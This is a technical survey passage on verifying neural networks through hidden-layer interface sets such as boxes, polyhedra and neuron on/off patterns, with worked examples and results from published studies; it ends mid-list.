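Boxes fit the narrow region poorly because its cut-layer values form a tilted rectangle. Along the edge where b = a + 0.8, a box stretching from a = p to a = q must contain the corner (p, q + 0.8), which is safe only if q is below 2.5p − 0.8. The edge starts at a = 0.6, so the first box must stop before a = 0.7, the second before 0.95 and the third before 1.575. A fourth is needed to reach the end of the edge at a = 2.6. Dividing the range of a at 0.69, 0.9 and 1.4 gives four boxes that cover the whole rectangle, and interval arithmetic can prove sufficiency on each. The single inequality b − a ≤ 0.8 can replace all four boxes.

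Clusters are more useful when the values fall into separate groups, as in the earlier example with two intervals, where no convex set could work. The engineer can do the suffix proof for each box separately, or use one program with a binary variable for each box, require exactly one of these variables to be 1, and apply the bounds of the selected box.

More clusters give a tighter set, but each box is built from fewer recordings. Wu and colleagues divide the overall box into a grid and measure tightness as the share of cells that the smaller boxes touch. They warn that very small clusters overfit, and in the extreme case a cluster of one recording gives a box that contains only that point. But in their experiments on handwritten digits, the boxes were usually too coarse. The number of ordinary images accepted hardly changed until the clustering threshold was very small, in most cases below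 0.1.

*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) compares clustering methods. For fully connected ReLU networks, it groups inputs that produce similar combinations of on and off neurons, then draws boxes around the values before the ReLU is applied. Each box gives every neuron a range of values, and if nb of these ranges include zero, the box can correspond to as many as 2^nb separate pieces of the input space. Grouping by similar on/off combinations keeps nb low. This would also help a verifier, which does not need to split a neuron into on and off cases if its range excludes zero. For image networks, the paper reports that k-means did worse than complete linkage, which merges groups according to their farthest members and so favours compact ones.

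### The Audi waypoint network

In their study of Audi's waypoint network, Cheng and colleagues derived a polyhedron from data and carried out a suffix proof with it. The network is a backup for a system that detects objects and lane markings. The images came from one stretch of the A9 motorway in Germany, in varying weather and from different lanes.

A small classifier on the cut-layer values stands in for "the road bends right", so the proof involves only this classifier and the last few layers of the network. A solver searches for a list of cut-layer values z that meets three conditions:

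1. z lies in the polyhedron built from the training activations.
2. The classifier, given z, answers that the road bends right.
3. The remaining layers turn z into a forbidden output, which linear inequalities describe.

If no such z exists, the property holds for every image that the classifier accepts and whose activations lie in the polyhedron. The layers after the cut contained only ReLUs and batch normalization, which in a trained network rescales and shifts values, so a mixed-integer program could represent them exactly.

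Cheng and colleagues first bounded each neuron by its minimum and maximum recorded values, but these bounds were often too loose to prove anything meaningful. In some cases they therefore added the minimum and maximum difference between adjacent neurons. A single array operation computes all the differences, so a monitor can check them while the network is running. They do not report which proofs needed the differences, or what share of new images fell inside the resulting polyhedron.

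With these sets they could conditionally rule out steering to the far left on a right-hand bend, but not going straight. They suspect the network is at fault, which is plausible because "straight" is much closer than "far left" to the correct answer on a gentle bend. But the polyhedron may also contain values that no image produces, or the classifier may accept values that belong to straight roads. A solver's counterexample is a list of cut-layer values, which cannot distinguish between these explanations without an image that produces them.

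The method did not reach the proof stage for road users in adjacent lanes, because the late layers seem to have discarded the information the classifier needed. If images with and without a neighbouring car produce the same values at the cut layer, no classifier at that layer can separate them, however much data it has. The engineer then has to cut the network at an earlier layer or prove the property for both kinds of image together.

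Even a good classifier makes mistakes. Every image falls into one of four groups, whose probabilities add up to 1:

| | Road bends right | Road does not bend right |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier accepts | α | β |
| Classifier rejects | γ | 1 − α − β − γ |

The proof covers the images in group β, although it doesn't need to. Including them may make the proof fail but cannot make its conclusion wrong. The proof does not cover group γ, so Cheng and colleagues claim the property only with probability 1 − γ.

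This probability is taken over all images, including those to which the property does not apply. If 2% of images show a right bend and the classifier misses half of them, γ is 1% and the claim holds with probability 99%, even though the proof does not cover half of the right bends. The share of right bends that the classifier misses, γ/(α + γ), is more informative and is 50% in this example. If activations leave the polyhedron with probability η, the guaranteed probability falls to 1 − γ − η. Both γ and η depend on the traffic from which the images come, and one stretch of motorway may not represent other roads.

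Training a classifier for each scene requires labelled images. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, instead use CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They split an image classifier into an encoder and a short head, and learn a linear map, plus a constant, from the encoder's output to CLIP's image representation. To compare how strongly an image expresses two concepts, such as "wheels" and "ears", they measure the angle between its representation and that of each concept's caption. The length of the image's representation cancels out of the comparison, leaving one linear inequality in the cut-layer values. A suffix proof could include this inequality without any additional ReLUs. Whether CLIP's representation of "wheels" matches what a person means by the word is still an empirical question, so an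 error like γ remains.

### Outliers, trimming and margins

A single unusual recording can widen a range considerably, and further data never narrows it. Some methods therefore leave some recordings out. Henzinger and colleagues ignore training inputs that the network misclassifies, because their monitor then missed fewer unfamiliar inputs. Yahiaoui and colleagues allow leaving out both misclassified inputs and those the network classifies with low confidence.

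Trimming makes sufficiency easier to prove. Of the five recordings, (1.3, 1.7) has the smallest a. Omitting it raises the lower bound that interval arithmetic guarantees for c over the box from 0.09 to 0.44. But coverage of the narrow region falls from 80% to 54%, and the engineer already knows that containment fails, because the omitted value came from a permitted input.

Leaving out misclassified inputs is worse in a proof than in a monitor, because a recording is a counterexample if its input is permitted and its output violates the property. In the wide region, for example, an engineer might record the input (1, 1), notice that the network gets it wrong and discard it as noise. The remaining recordings could still give a box that passes the sufficiency check, even though the discarded one showed that the property is false.

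The opposite adjustment is to enlarge the set to include values slightly beyond the recorded ones. Henzinger and colleagues enlarged their boxes by 10% for a dataset of traffic signs that had fewer than 1,000 training images per class. In a test on handwritten digits, with five familiar digits and five unfamiliar ones, enlarging by 9% would have eliminated false alarms. These percentages come from trial and error on particular datasets.

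A margin can also be computed using the network. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) replaces each training input with the set of all inputs that differ from it by at most Δ in every coordinate. Interval arithmetic, or a more precise method, bounds the prefix's outputs on each set, and the box is built from the minimum and maximum of these bounds instead of the recorded values. Any new input within Δ of a training input is therefore guaranteed to produce activations inside the box. On a laboratory race track, this reduced the false alarm rate from 0.62% to 0.125%, while the monitor detected unusual conditions such as darkness or ice about as often as before.

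The margin must also be small enough for the suffix proof to succeed. In the running example, changing both inputs by up to Δ changes a and b by up to 2Δ. With Δ = 0.05, the box around the five recordings grows to a in [1.2, 3.6] and b in [0, 2.9], which is still safe because 0.4 × 2.9 = 1.16 is less than 1.2, the smallest value of a. With Δ = 0.1, the box contains the unsafe point (a, b) = (1.1, 3). A difference bound fixes this again. Subtracting the intervals for each recording shows that b − a is at most 1, and the larger set is safe with that constraint.

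*Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025) encodes points sampled from a region, takes the convex hull of the encodings, and extends it by a distance ε in every direction. For a suitable ε, the extended hull contains the encodings of the entire region with probability at least 1 − δ. The distance depends on δ and the number of samples. The argument also uses the encoder's Lipschitz constant, which limits how far apart the encodings of two nearby inputs can be.

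### Larger networks and transformers

Recent work encloses hidden activations in much larger models, mostly to detect unusual or harmful inputs. Yahiaoui and colleagues tested clustered boxes on two image transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, using the output of the last encoder block. They score each input by how many recorded ranges its activations fall outside, or by how far, instead of accepting or rejecting it. They report how often an unfamiliar image scores higher than an ordinary one, where guessing would give 50%. On unfamiliar images that resemble the ImageNet training data, their best versions reached 82.3% and 83.0% for the two networks, against 80.1% and 79.0% for the best competing methods. On images that differ more obviously, another method did slightly better.

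The boxes therefore carry useful information about transformer activations, but this is not evidence that they contain the activations of every ordinary image. An ordinary image can fall outside several ranges and still score lower than most unfamiliar images, but falling outside even one range breaks containment. The version for convolutional networks would also be awkward to use in a proof, because it divides some of the recorded values by the norm of the whole vector, which produces curved boundaries that a linear program cannot represent exactly.

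For language models, Chen and colleagues separate the recordings instead of enclosing them. They collect hidden values from texts labelled safe or unsafe, pass them through one additional ReLU layer, and train a fixed number of linear inequalities to tell the two groups apart. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) describes the same training goal, which is that each safe example should satisfy every inequality by a margin and each unsafe one should violate at least one by a margin. This scales to thousands of dimensions because the engineer chooses the number of inequalities. But the resulting set may leave out some safe examples and include some unsafe ones. Its test accuracy was about 91% on Llama2-7B and Ministral-8B and 84% on Qwen2-1.5B. Since the labels describe texts, the method also gives no proof about what the remaining layers do.

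*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) carries out a proof using a trained autoencoder, which compresses images to a few numbers and reconstructs them. The paper draws convex polytopes in the compressed space and joins the decoder to the driving controller. The combined network has few inputs, and a verifier can check it over each polytope. The proof applies to the images that the decoder generates, so its relevance on the road depends on how closely those images match what the camera records.

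The number of values is also a problem. *Prophecy* (2025) describes recording activations from a large CLIP model on 5,173 images of cars and trucks, with 263,168 values for each image. A box would need 526,336 bounds, which is manageable, but an octagon would involve about 35 billion pairs of neurons. The paper also cites earlier findings that a few "massive activations" in language and vision-language models are far larger than the rest. A box can accommodate them because each neuron has its own range. However, a margin of the same absolute size for every neuron would be too small for these few or too large for all the others, so the margin should be proportional to each neuron's range.

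## Sets built from on/off patterns of neurons

Boxes, polyhedra and hulls all depend on how large the recorded values are. An activation pattern ignores their sizes and keeps only which neurons were on. It requires certain neurons of the cut layer to be on and certain others to be off, and leaves the rest free. As a set of cut-layer values, it is

An on/off pattern defines the set of activation vectors S = {z : zj > 0 if neuron j must be on, zj = 0 if it must be off, and zj ≥ 0 if it is free}.

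The smallest pattern containing a set of recordings fixes only the neurons that were in the same state in every recording. A program can find this pattern in one pass over the data. For the five recordings in the running example, the pattern has neuron a on and neuron b free in the first layer, and neuron c on and neuron d off in the second.

### Signs without sizes

A pattern sets no upper limit on a neuron that is on or free, so if it contains a list of values, it also contains the same list multiplied by 1,000. This does not affect a property about which score is higher, because the running network has no biases and multiplying the cut-layer values by a positive number multiplies both scores by that number. It would matter for the property that y1 is at most 2 on the narrow region. That property is true, because y1 equals c there and c never exceeds 1.6. The second-layer box around the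 five recordings passes sufficiency, since its largest c is 1.25. But every pattern that contains the recordings also contains c = 3 with d = 0, so no such pattern passes.

For the original property, y1 > y2, ignoring activation sizes is an advantage. By area, the second-layer box covers 82% of the narrow region and 63% of the wide one. The pattern with c on and d off covers all of the narrow region and just over 90% of the wide one, leaving out exactly the inputs on which the property fails.

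At the first layer, though, even requiring both a and b to be on is not sufficient, because the unsafe pair (0.1, 1) also meets that requirement. Safety depends on the ratio of a to b, which can't be determined from their signs. The on/off pattern at the second layer does give information about this ratio, because c is on exactly when a > 0.4b. A pattern works at a given layer only if the neurons there switch on or off close to where the property starts to fail.

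Finer patterns would be intermediate between on/off patterns and boxes. Gopinath and colleagues mention thresholds above zero as future work, and Geng, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, suggest distinguishing outputs up to 1 from larger ones.

### Values in the set and values that inputs produce

S is sufficient only if the suffix behaves correctly on every value in it. Gopinath and colleagues use a weaker condition, under which a pattern is valid if every network input that follows it leads to a required output. The suffix may therefore behave incorrectly on values that fit the pattern but that no input produces.

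The two conditions differ on the running network. The second-layer pattern that requires c to be on and leaves d free fails sufficiency, because its set includes the point c = 1, d = 2, where y2 exceeds y1. But c is on only if a > 0.4b, and d is on only if a < 0.2b, so no input turns both on. Every input that turns c on therefore has d = 0 and satisfies the property, so the pattern is valid under the weaker definition.

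Either condition, together with containment, proves the property. The weaker one accepts patterns that fix fewer neurons and so cover more inputs, but it requires the verifier to keep the prefix in the second proof, so the network it analyses is no smaller than before. The proof may still be easier because fixed neurons cannot switch between on and off. Geng and colleagues replace the ReLU of an "on" neuron in the verifier Marabou with two linear constraints, one setting the neuron's output equal to its weighted sum and one keeping that sum at or above zero.

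Because the stronger condition depends only on the suffix, an engineer can also reuse its proof after retraining only the prefix. A proof of the weaker condition might no longer hold, because the new prefix might produce values that the old one never did.

### Shapes in input space

An on/off pattern at the cut layer always defines a convex set of values at that layer, but the inputs that produce the pattern may not form a convex region. Gopinath and colleagues show that the input region is convex if the pattern also fixes the on/off state of every earlier neuron that feeds into the neurons it includes.

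They argue layer by layer that the inputs sharing an on/off pattern form a convex set. A first-layer neuron takes a weighted sum of the inputs, so requiring it to be on or off adds one linear inequality. Once the pattern fixes the first layer, each of its neurons outputs either its weighted sum or zero. The second layer's weighted sums are then also linear in the inputs, so fixing a second-layer neuron adds another linear inequality. The same holds at every later layer, so the whole set is defined by linear inequalities and is therefore convex.

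In the running network, neuron a is on and neuron b is off exactly when x1 > x2 and x1 + x2 ≤ 0. Then c is on and d is off, so the property holds. However, the corner (1, −1) is the only point in the narrow region that satisfies both inequalities.

A pattern at a later layer does not fix the states of the earlier neurons, and each combination of those states contributes a convex piece. The second-layer pattern with c on has two pieces. In one, a and b are both on and x2 is below 3/7 of x1. In the other, the region just described, a is on and b is off. These two happen to join into a convex wedge, but the union of the pieces is often not convex. For example, the inputs (2, 1) and (−2, 1) both leave d off, but (0, 1), halfway between them, turns it on. With k earlier neurons there can be up to 2^k pieces, though many combinations of states never occur.

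A single pattern in a later layer can therefore group inputs that lie far apart. This is useful for image classes because two pictures of the same digit may differ in most of their pixels.

### Mining patterns with decision trees

The smallest pattern containing all the recordings may fail the sufficiency condition, as it does at the first layer of the running network. Gopinath and colleagues therefore use some recordings with good outputs and some with bad outputs, and look for patterns that separate the two groups.

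1. They run the network on many inputs. For each one, they record the state of every neuron in the chosen layer and whether the output has the required property.
2. They train a decision tree to predict whether the property holds. Each branching in the tree tests whether one neuron is on, so every path to a leaf that predicts "yes" is a pattern.
3. They discard a pattern if any recorded input follows it but lacks the property. The patterns that remain are called pure.
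4. They sort these patterns by support, which is the number of recorded inputs that follow each one, and send them to a verifier.
5. If the verifier finds a counterexample, they strengthen the pattern by fixing more neurons. They first add every neuron in the layer that had the same state on all the recorded inputs following the pattern. If the proof still fails, they fix the whole layer to its states on one of those inputs. If that fails as well, they discard the pattern.

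The paper illustrates the method on the running network with five other inputs. The inputs (0, −1) and (1, −1) turn a on and b off, and the property holds. The input (0, 1) turns a off and b on, and the property fails. The inputs (1, 0) and (4, 3) turn both neurons on, but the property holds only for (1, 0), so no first-layer pattern can separate them. The tree yields one pure pattern, with a on and b off.

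A tree that tested b first could have stopped at "b off", which is equally pure on these five inputs. A verifier would reject that pattern, because (−1, 0) turns both neurons off and the two scores tie at zero. Neuron a is on for both recorded inputs with b off, so the first strengthening step would add "a on" to the pattern, and the proof would then succeed.

Strengthening can make a pattern much narrower. On the aircraft collision-avoidance network, one proof succeeded only after strengthening had fixed 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. An alternative is to add the counterexample to the data and train a new tree, much as ICE returns negative examples to its learner. Gopinath and colleagues warn that this may take too many verifier calls.

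### Removing requirements from one input's pattern

Their second method starts from a single input with the required output and uses the verifier instead of more data. The verifier first checks the full on/off pattern of the hidden neurons on that input. The method then frees whole layers, starting with the last, until the proof fails. It restores the layer that caused the failure and tries to free its neurons one at a time. The number of verifier calls is at most the number of layers plus the width of the widest layer.

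If even the full pattern does not guarantee the required output, the method adds that output as a further condition. The network is linear inside the pattern's region, so for properties such as "the first score is highest", this condition adds only more linear inequalities on the inputs.

In the running network, the input (1, −1) turns a and c on and b and d off. The proof still holds after freeing the second layer, because the first-layer states determine the second-layer states. It fails after freeing the first layer, or a or b alone, so the method again returns the pattern with a on and b off. Because the method frees later layers first, it returns this pattern, which covers one point of the narrow region, instead of the second-layer pattern that covers the whole region.

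Gopinath and colleagues tried both methods on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images, using a network with ten layers of ten neurons. The removal method produced 22 patterns, each of which fixed every neuron in at least the first layer. Half covered 19 training images or fewer, and the largest covered 3,904. The six single-layer decision-tree patterns they list each covered between 3,075 and 5,333 images. Since each digit has roughly 6,000 training images, a few of these patterns come close to covering a whole class. Most of the six fix only six or seven of the layer's ten neurons.

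They also used unproved patterns to speed up a larger digit classifier. If an image's activations at an early layer match a pattern associated with a digit, the program returns that digit and skips the remaining layers. They kept only patterns that were right on at least 98% of matching validation images, which cut the running time by 22% and reduced accuracy from 99.43% to 99.03%. That may be a worthwhile trade-off for a classifier, but a pattern with even one exception can't be used as an interface.

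### Counting how often each neuron is on

Geng and colleagues look for one pattern per class, using only the training images with that label. For each neuron, they compute the share of these images that turn it on. Given a threshold δ, the neuron must be on if the share is at least δ, must be off if the share is at most 1 − δ, and is free otherwise. A lower threshold fixes more neurons and gives a smaller set.

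Their patterns include neurons from all hidden layers, so they do not describe an interface at a single cut. The logic of the two-part proof still applies, but the second part covers the whole network under the pattern's restrictions.

The threshold applies to each neuron separately, so it does not guarantee that the same share of images follows the whole pattern. Suppose 100 neurons are each on for 99% of the images, but each is off for a different 1%. A threshold of 0.99 requires all 100 to be on, and no image satisfies that. With a threshold of δ, a pattern that fixes k neurons is guaranteed to cover only a share 1 − k(1 − δ) of the images used to build it. This share is already zero in the example, and the real patterns fix over 700 neurons. Geng and colleagues formally define their relaxed patterns by the share of images that follow all the requirements at once, and describe the counting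 method as an approximation.

In practice, exceptions overlap, so coverage falls less than it could in the worst case. The table shows their counts summed over the ten digits on the 10,000 MNIST test images.

| Threshold | Images following their own digit's pattern | Cases of an image following another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
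| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

Lowering the threshold from 1.00 to 0.99 removes most of the wrong matches and about a fifth of the right ones. Lowering it further removes most of the remaining coverage for little benefit.

At 0.99, Marabou proved that the network classifies every input following the pattern for digit 1 as a 1. This pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of that digit. Proofs about small neighbourhoods of training images could not have achieved this coverage. For one test image of a 1, the closest training image differs by 0.53 in at least one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, but changing that training image by at most 0.2 per pixel is enough to make the network classify it as an 8.

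At a threshold of 0.99, following a digit's pattern does not always guarantee that the network classifies the input as that digit. When Geng and colleagues examined inputs within 0.3 of one image of a 9, Marabou found one that follows the pattern for 9 but that the network classifies as a 4. Geng and colleagues also proved that no input follows the patterns of two different digits at this threshold, so this input does not follow the pattern for 4.

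### Why patterns containing every training image fail

At a threshold of 1.0, the pattern for digit 1 covers 1,124 of the 1,135 test images, but it does not guarantee that the network outputs 1. Marabou found inputs that follow the pattern but that the network classifies as 0, 2, 8 or 9, all within 0.2 of a single image.

Geng and colleagues report that at 1.0 they can construct, for any two digits, an input that follows both digits' patterns. The network cannot answer correctly for both, so at least one of the two patterns contains an input with the wrong answer and is not sufficient. Since this holds for every pair, at most one of the ten patterns can be sufficient. Each digit's pattern also shares at least 93% of its fixed neurons with some other digit's pattern.

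More recordings would not help. A threshold of 1.0 fixes a neuron only if all the digit's training images agree on it, so the result is the smallest pattern containing those images. Conflicting patterns have an empty intersection, but patterns that contain the same recordings cannot conflict, so their intersection is another pattern and the smallest-set result applies. For at least nine of the ten digits, no pattern that contains every training image of the digit is sufficient.

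The same conclusion holds for a cut at any one layer. A one-layer pattern containing all the training images fixes only neurons on which those images agree, so every input that follows the all-layer pattern, including the one with the wrong answer, also follows the one-layer pattern.

Patterns may still be fine enough to describe a digit despite this failure, because the method counts every image labelled 1, including any that the network misclassifies. A single misclassified training image makes the pattern insufficient, since the pattern contains that image's activations. If an engineer repeated the test without such images, a failure would be better evidence against the template. However, such images are still counterexamples to a claim about every image of a 1.

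### Results on CIFAR-10

Geng and colleagues also tested a convolutional network with 2,568 ReLU neurons on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. They found no pattern at a threshold of 1.0 because no neuron was in the same state for every training image of a class. The smallest pattern containing all of a class's training images therefore leaves every neuron free and includes every input.

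For lower thresholds, they took seven images from the 2021 verification competition that were each known to have a nearby misclassified input. They tested whether the failure disappears if the input must also follow the pattern of the image's class. They checked for only one wrong answer, the next class in the list. The table shows for how many of the seven images Marabou proved that no such failure exists.

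| Largest change to any pixel | Threshold 0.99 | Threshold 0.95 | Threshold 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.024 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.12 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

These results are much weaker than the proof for digit 1, which rules out all nine wrong answers for every input that follows the pattern. The lowest threshold gives the most proofs, but on MNIST the patterns at 0.90 covered only 8% of the test images. If coverage falls similarly on CIFAR-10, the proofs at 0.90 apply to few real photographs.

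### Searching for minimal patterns

A pattern mined by frequency may fix many neurons that the proof does not need, and fixing each one reduces coverage. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) look for minimal patterns, which pass verification but fail if any one of their fixed neurons is freed. They propose three algorithms, all starting from the frequency-mined pattern.

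Coarsen frees the fixed neurons one at a time, calls the verifier once for each, and fixes the neuron again if the proof fails. In the experiments, a neuron also stayed fixed if the verifier did not finish within five minutes, so the results are sound but may not be minimal.

Minimal patterns can differ greatly in coverage. Suppose Coarsen starts in the running network with a on, b off, c on and d off, and checks only values that inputs produce. If it frees first-layer neurons first, the final pattern requires only that c is on. If it frees second-layer neurons first, the final pattern requires only that a is on and b is off. Both patterns are minimal, but the first covers the whole narrow region and the second covers only one corner of it. An engineer should therefore try more than one order, or start by freeing the neurons whose requirements exclude the largest number of recorded inputs.

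StochCoarsen frees many neurons at once. In each round, it keeps each fixed neuron with probability θ and frees the others. If the new pattern passes, the search continues from there. Otherwise, it tries another random selection. If a minimal pattern has s neurons and θ = e^(−1/s), a round keeps all s of them with probability 1/e, or about 37%. Since s is unknown in advance, the longer preprint *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adjusts θ during the search, lowering it after a success and raising it after a failure.

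OptAdvPrune uses adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make the network give a wrong answer. A sufficient pattern must exclude every such input, so it must fix at least one neuron whose state on that input differs from the required one. The algorithm keeps every neuron that differs on at least one adversarial example and frees the rest. In the running network, suppose the pattern requires a on, c on and d off. The input (1, 0.5) turns a on and leaves c and d off, so the scores tie and the property fails. Only c differs from the pattern, so every sufficient weakening of the pattern must keep c fixed. If several neurons differ, at least one of them must stay fixed, but the example does not determine which.

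For digit 1 on a network with four layers of 256 neurons, Geng and colleagues report these results.

| Method | Fixed neurons | Verifier calls | Test images covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency threshold of 0.99 | 745 | 1 | 70.11% |
| Coarsen | 491 | 745 | 98.59% |
| StochCoarsen | 559 | 27 | 93.68% |
| OptAdvPrune | 630 | 18 | 85.51% |

The starting pattern's coverage conflicts with the 84% that the 2023 paper reports for the same dataset, digit and threshold. The gain from Coarsen is large by either figure. Coarsen's final pattern also contains 98.90% of the training images. It could not contain them all, because the pattern at threshold 1.0 already fails for this digit.

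Results were similar on a smaller network that classifies breast tumours. For one of its two classes, Coarsen reduced the pattern from 102 neurons to 31, and coverage of the test data rose from 81% to 95%.

Geng and colleagues describe the neurons found by OptAdvPrune as an upper bound on those that appear in any minimal pattern. In the tumour network, however, OptAdvPrune found only 25 of the 31 neurons that Coarsen kept for that class. Either the attacks missed some adversarial examples that matter, or Coarsen's pattern was not minimal. The final verifier call is therefore essential, because it makes the result sound regardless of how the algorithm chose the neurons.

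They also estimate that minimal patterns cover far larger volumes of input space, up to 10⁹ times larger for digit 4. A small difference in width can produce that factor, because the images have 784 pixels and widening a 784-dimensional box by less than 3% in every direction multiplies its volume by 10⁹. Coverage of test images is therefore a better measure than volume.

Verification is still the limiting step for larger networks. The 2024 preprint applied OptAdvPrune to the 8,192 neurons in the fully connected layers of VGG-19, an image classifier. The resulting patterns covered between 23% and 41% of the test images in five classes, but no available verifier could check them.

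### Patterns as specifications

Geng and colleagues also propose using verified patterns as specifications, and call the one for digit 1 a "reasonable machine-checkable definition of digit 1". In the 2025 paper, they argue that a verifier needs a description of what a 1 looks like, but people use machine learning precisely because they cannot write that description, so it has to be learned. They regard the usual alternative, requiring a constant answer in a small neighbourhood of each labelled image, as a learned specification too, but a badly overfitted one.

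A pattern mined from a network describes what the network does, which may not be what it should do. The proof for digit 1 shows that the network classifies every input that follows the pattern as a 1, but not that those inputs look like a 1. Gopinath and colleagues extracted a pattern from an image of a 1 that their network misclassified as a 2, and obtained a box of images that were all misclassified the same way. They used the box for debugging, but the mathematics is the same as for a correct answer.

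Geng and colleagues have a partial reply. They mine each pattern from images that people labelled, and on the test set only 24 matches at the 0.99 threshold disagree with the labels. At a threshold of 1.0, they show misclassified test images, such as ones labelled 7 that the network classifies as 1, and argue that the labels look wrong to a human. This is good evidence that the patterns match human judgement on ordinary scans of digits, but weaker evidence about the rest of the set, which contains every input that turns the right neurons on and off, including meaningless noise.

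Their treatment of counterexamples is harder to defend. If a verifier finds a misclassified input that follows the pattern and looks like a real image, they count it as a failure of the network. If the input doesn't look like a real image, they suggest using it to refine the pattern. This is sensible when searching for a useful intermediate step in a proof. But if engineers revise a specification when the network fails it, the specification is not an independent test of the network.

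The objection is much weaker when a pattern serves as an interface in a two-part proof. The input region and the required outputs then come from outside the network, and a badly chosen pattern can only make one of the two proofs fail. The objection matters more for input classes such as "images of a 1", where the pattern may end up being treated as the definition of the class. The proof for digit 1 does not cover all images of a 1, since 176 of the test images fall outside the pattern. Retraining the network would also change which neurons respond to a 1, so the definition would change even though the digit had not.

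## Proving that every permitted input lands in the set

A set S guessed from recordings, whether a box or an on/off pattern, can be used in a proof only after someone proves that the prefix g maps every permitted input into S. If formulas define the input region, this is a verification problem with g as the network and S as the set that must contain its outputs, and a verifier may prove it directly. If it cannot, the guess may still be useful, because an engineer can deal separately with the inputs that miss S or adjust S until the proof succeeds.

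### Verifying the prefix

To show containment in a box over n neurons, a verifier must prove 2n inequalities, one lower and one upper bound per neuron. A polyhedron requires one inequality per face, and an on/off pattern requires one per fixed neuron. The verifier can prove each inequality separately, because a value lies in S exactly when it satisfies all of them. A union of boxes is harder, because different inputs may land in different boxes and no single inequality has to hold for every input.

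The second-layer pattern with c on and d off requires 0.3x1 − 0.7x2 to be positive and −0.4x1 + 0.6x2 to be at most zero. On the narrow region, the first sum is at least 0.02 and the second is at most −0.16, so every input follows the pattern and the property holds. The wide region includes (1, 1), where the sums are −0.4 and 0.2, so containment fails there.

When containment fails, a verifier may return an input whose cut-layer values lie outside S. If running the suffix on those values gives a wrong output, as it does for (1, 1), the property is false and no interface set can prove it. If the output is correct, S was too small. For example, the half-plane a − 0.4b ≥ 0.62 excludes the input (1, 0.4), where a − 0.4b is 0.04 and the output is correct. Lowering the bound to 0.04 gives a half-plane that passes both checks.

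This repair worked in one step because (1, 0.4) happens to be the worst input in the region. The verifier could have returned (1.1, 0.3) instead, where a − 0.4b is 0.24, and the half-plane with that bound would have failed again. There is no limit on the number of such rounds. It is safer to have the verifier prove a lower bound on a − 0.4b over the whole region and to use that bound.

No box will work at this layer because of the unsafe corner, so the engineer needs a different template, a different cut, or a proof that does not require containment.

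### Proving the missed inputs separately

The suffix proof covers every input that lands in S. To complete the proof, it is enough to show that the network also behaves correctly on the inputs in A that miss S. This second proof involves the whole network, but on a smaller part of the input region.

The first-layer box around the five recordings misses about a fifth of the narrow region. The missed inputs form three triangles, each at a corner of the region.

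| Missed inputs | Corner | Share of the region | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| a above 3.5 | (3, −1) | 4% | Interval arithmetic gives c ≥ 1.25 and d = 0 |
| b above 2.8 | (3, 0.4) | 6% | Interval arithmetic gives c ≥ 0.32 and d = 0 |
| a below 1.3 | (1, 0.4) | 9% | Interval arithmetic fails; linear bounds give c ≥ 0.02 and d = 0 |

These three proofs and the suffix proof for the box together establish the property on the whole region, even though no box at this layer is a valid interface. Interval arithmetic is enough for most of the region, and the more precise method is needed only near (1, 0.4).

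On the wide region, the same procedure fails for inputs with a < 1.3, and a verifier can return (1, 1) as a counterexample. A counterexample at this stage always disproves the property, because it is a permitted input with a wrong output. A counterexample to containment, however, may only show that S was too small.

The query refers to hidden values as well as inputs and outputs, and not every tool accepts such queries. Gopinath and colleagues had to modify the verifier Reluplex to constrain neurons inside the network. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), a new version of the standard language for verification problems, lets users name a hidden layer in a specification and constrain its values.

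The number of cases is also a concern when a box covers many neurons. Each neuron's value can lie below, inside or above its range, so splitting p neurons independently gives 3^p combinations. Once one neuron has left its range, however, the others don't need to be split, so 2p + 1 cases are enough. In one case, every neuron is inside its range. Each neuron adds two more, in which it lies below or above its range while all the neurons before it in the list stay inside theirs.

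*BernBRS* (2026), which works backward from outputs to inputs in networks with polynomial activation functions, nests its splits to reach the same count. It sets each chosen neuron's central range from the mean and standard deviation of sampled values. The samples decide only where to split. The cases cover every possible value wherever the boundaries lie, so a poor sample cannot make the result wrong, though it can leave most of the difficulty in one case.

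Verifiers also repeat much of the same reasoning across related cases. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) avoids some of this repetition by reusing conflicts when a verifier repeatedly divides an input region. A conflict is a combination of decisions, such as neuron states, that the verifier has found to be impossible. Each part lies within the region it came from, so a combination that is impossible in the region is also impossible in the part, and the verifier can reuse the conflict when it searches there.

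### The collision-avoidance proofs

Gopinath and colleagues used both approaches for their three collision-avoidance properties. Each property requires the advisory "clear of conflict" for every input in a region of distances, angles and speeds. They started all three proofs from the same fifth-layer pattern.

| | Property 1 | Property 2 | Property 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded inputs in the region that follow the pattern | 195 of 195 | 5,276 of 7,618 | 256 of 441 |
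| Proofs based on the pattern | 7 minutes | about 1 hour | within 6 minutes |
| Proofs for the remaining inputs | none needed | longest job 2 hours 10 minutes | longest job 1 hour 30 minutes |
| Direct proof with Reluplex | about 31 minutes | no answer after 12 hours | about 5 hours |

The proof of Property 1 has two parts. The suffix proof took 5 minutes and needed the strengthened pattern, which fixes 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. A pattern this narrow could easily have failed containment, but Reluplex proved in 2 minutes that every input in the region follows it. Those 48 neurons therefore never switch within the region, a large simplification found from the recordings with little computation.

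For properties 2 and 3, no single pattern covered all the recorded inputs in the region, so containment was out of the question. Gopinath and colleagues split the inputs into cases instead:

1. For every recorded input that followed the fifth-layer pattern, they took the on/off states of all neurons in the first five layers. Each distinct combination defines a convex region of inputs.
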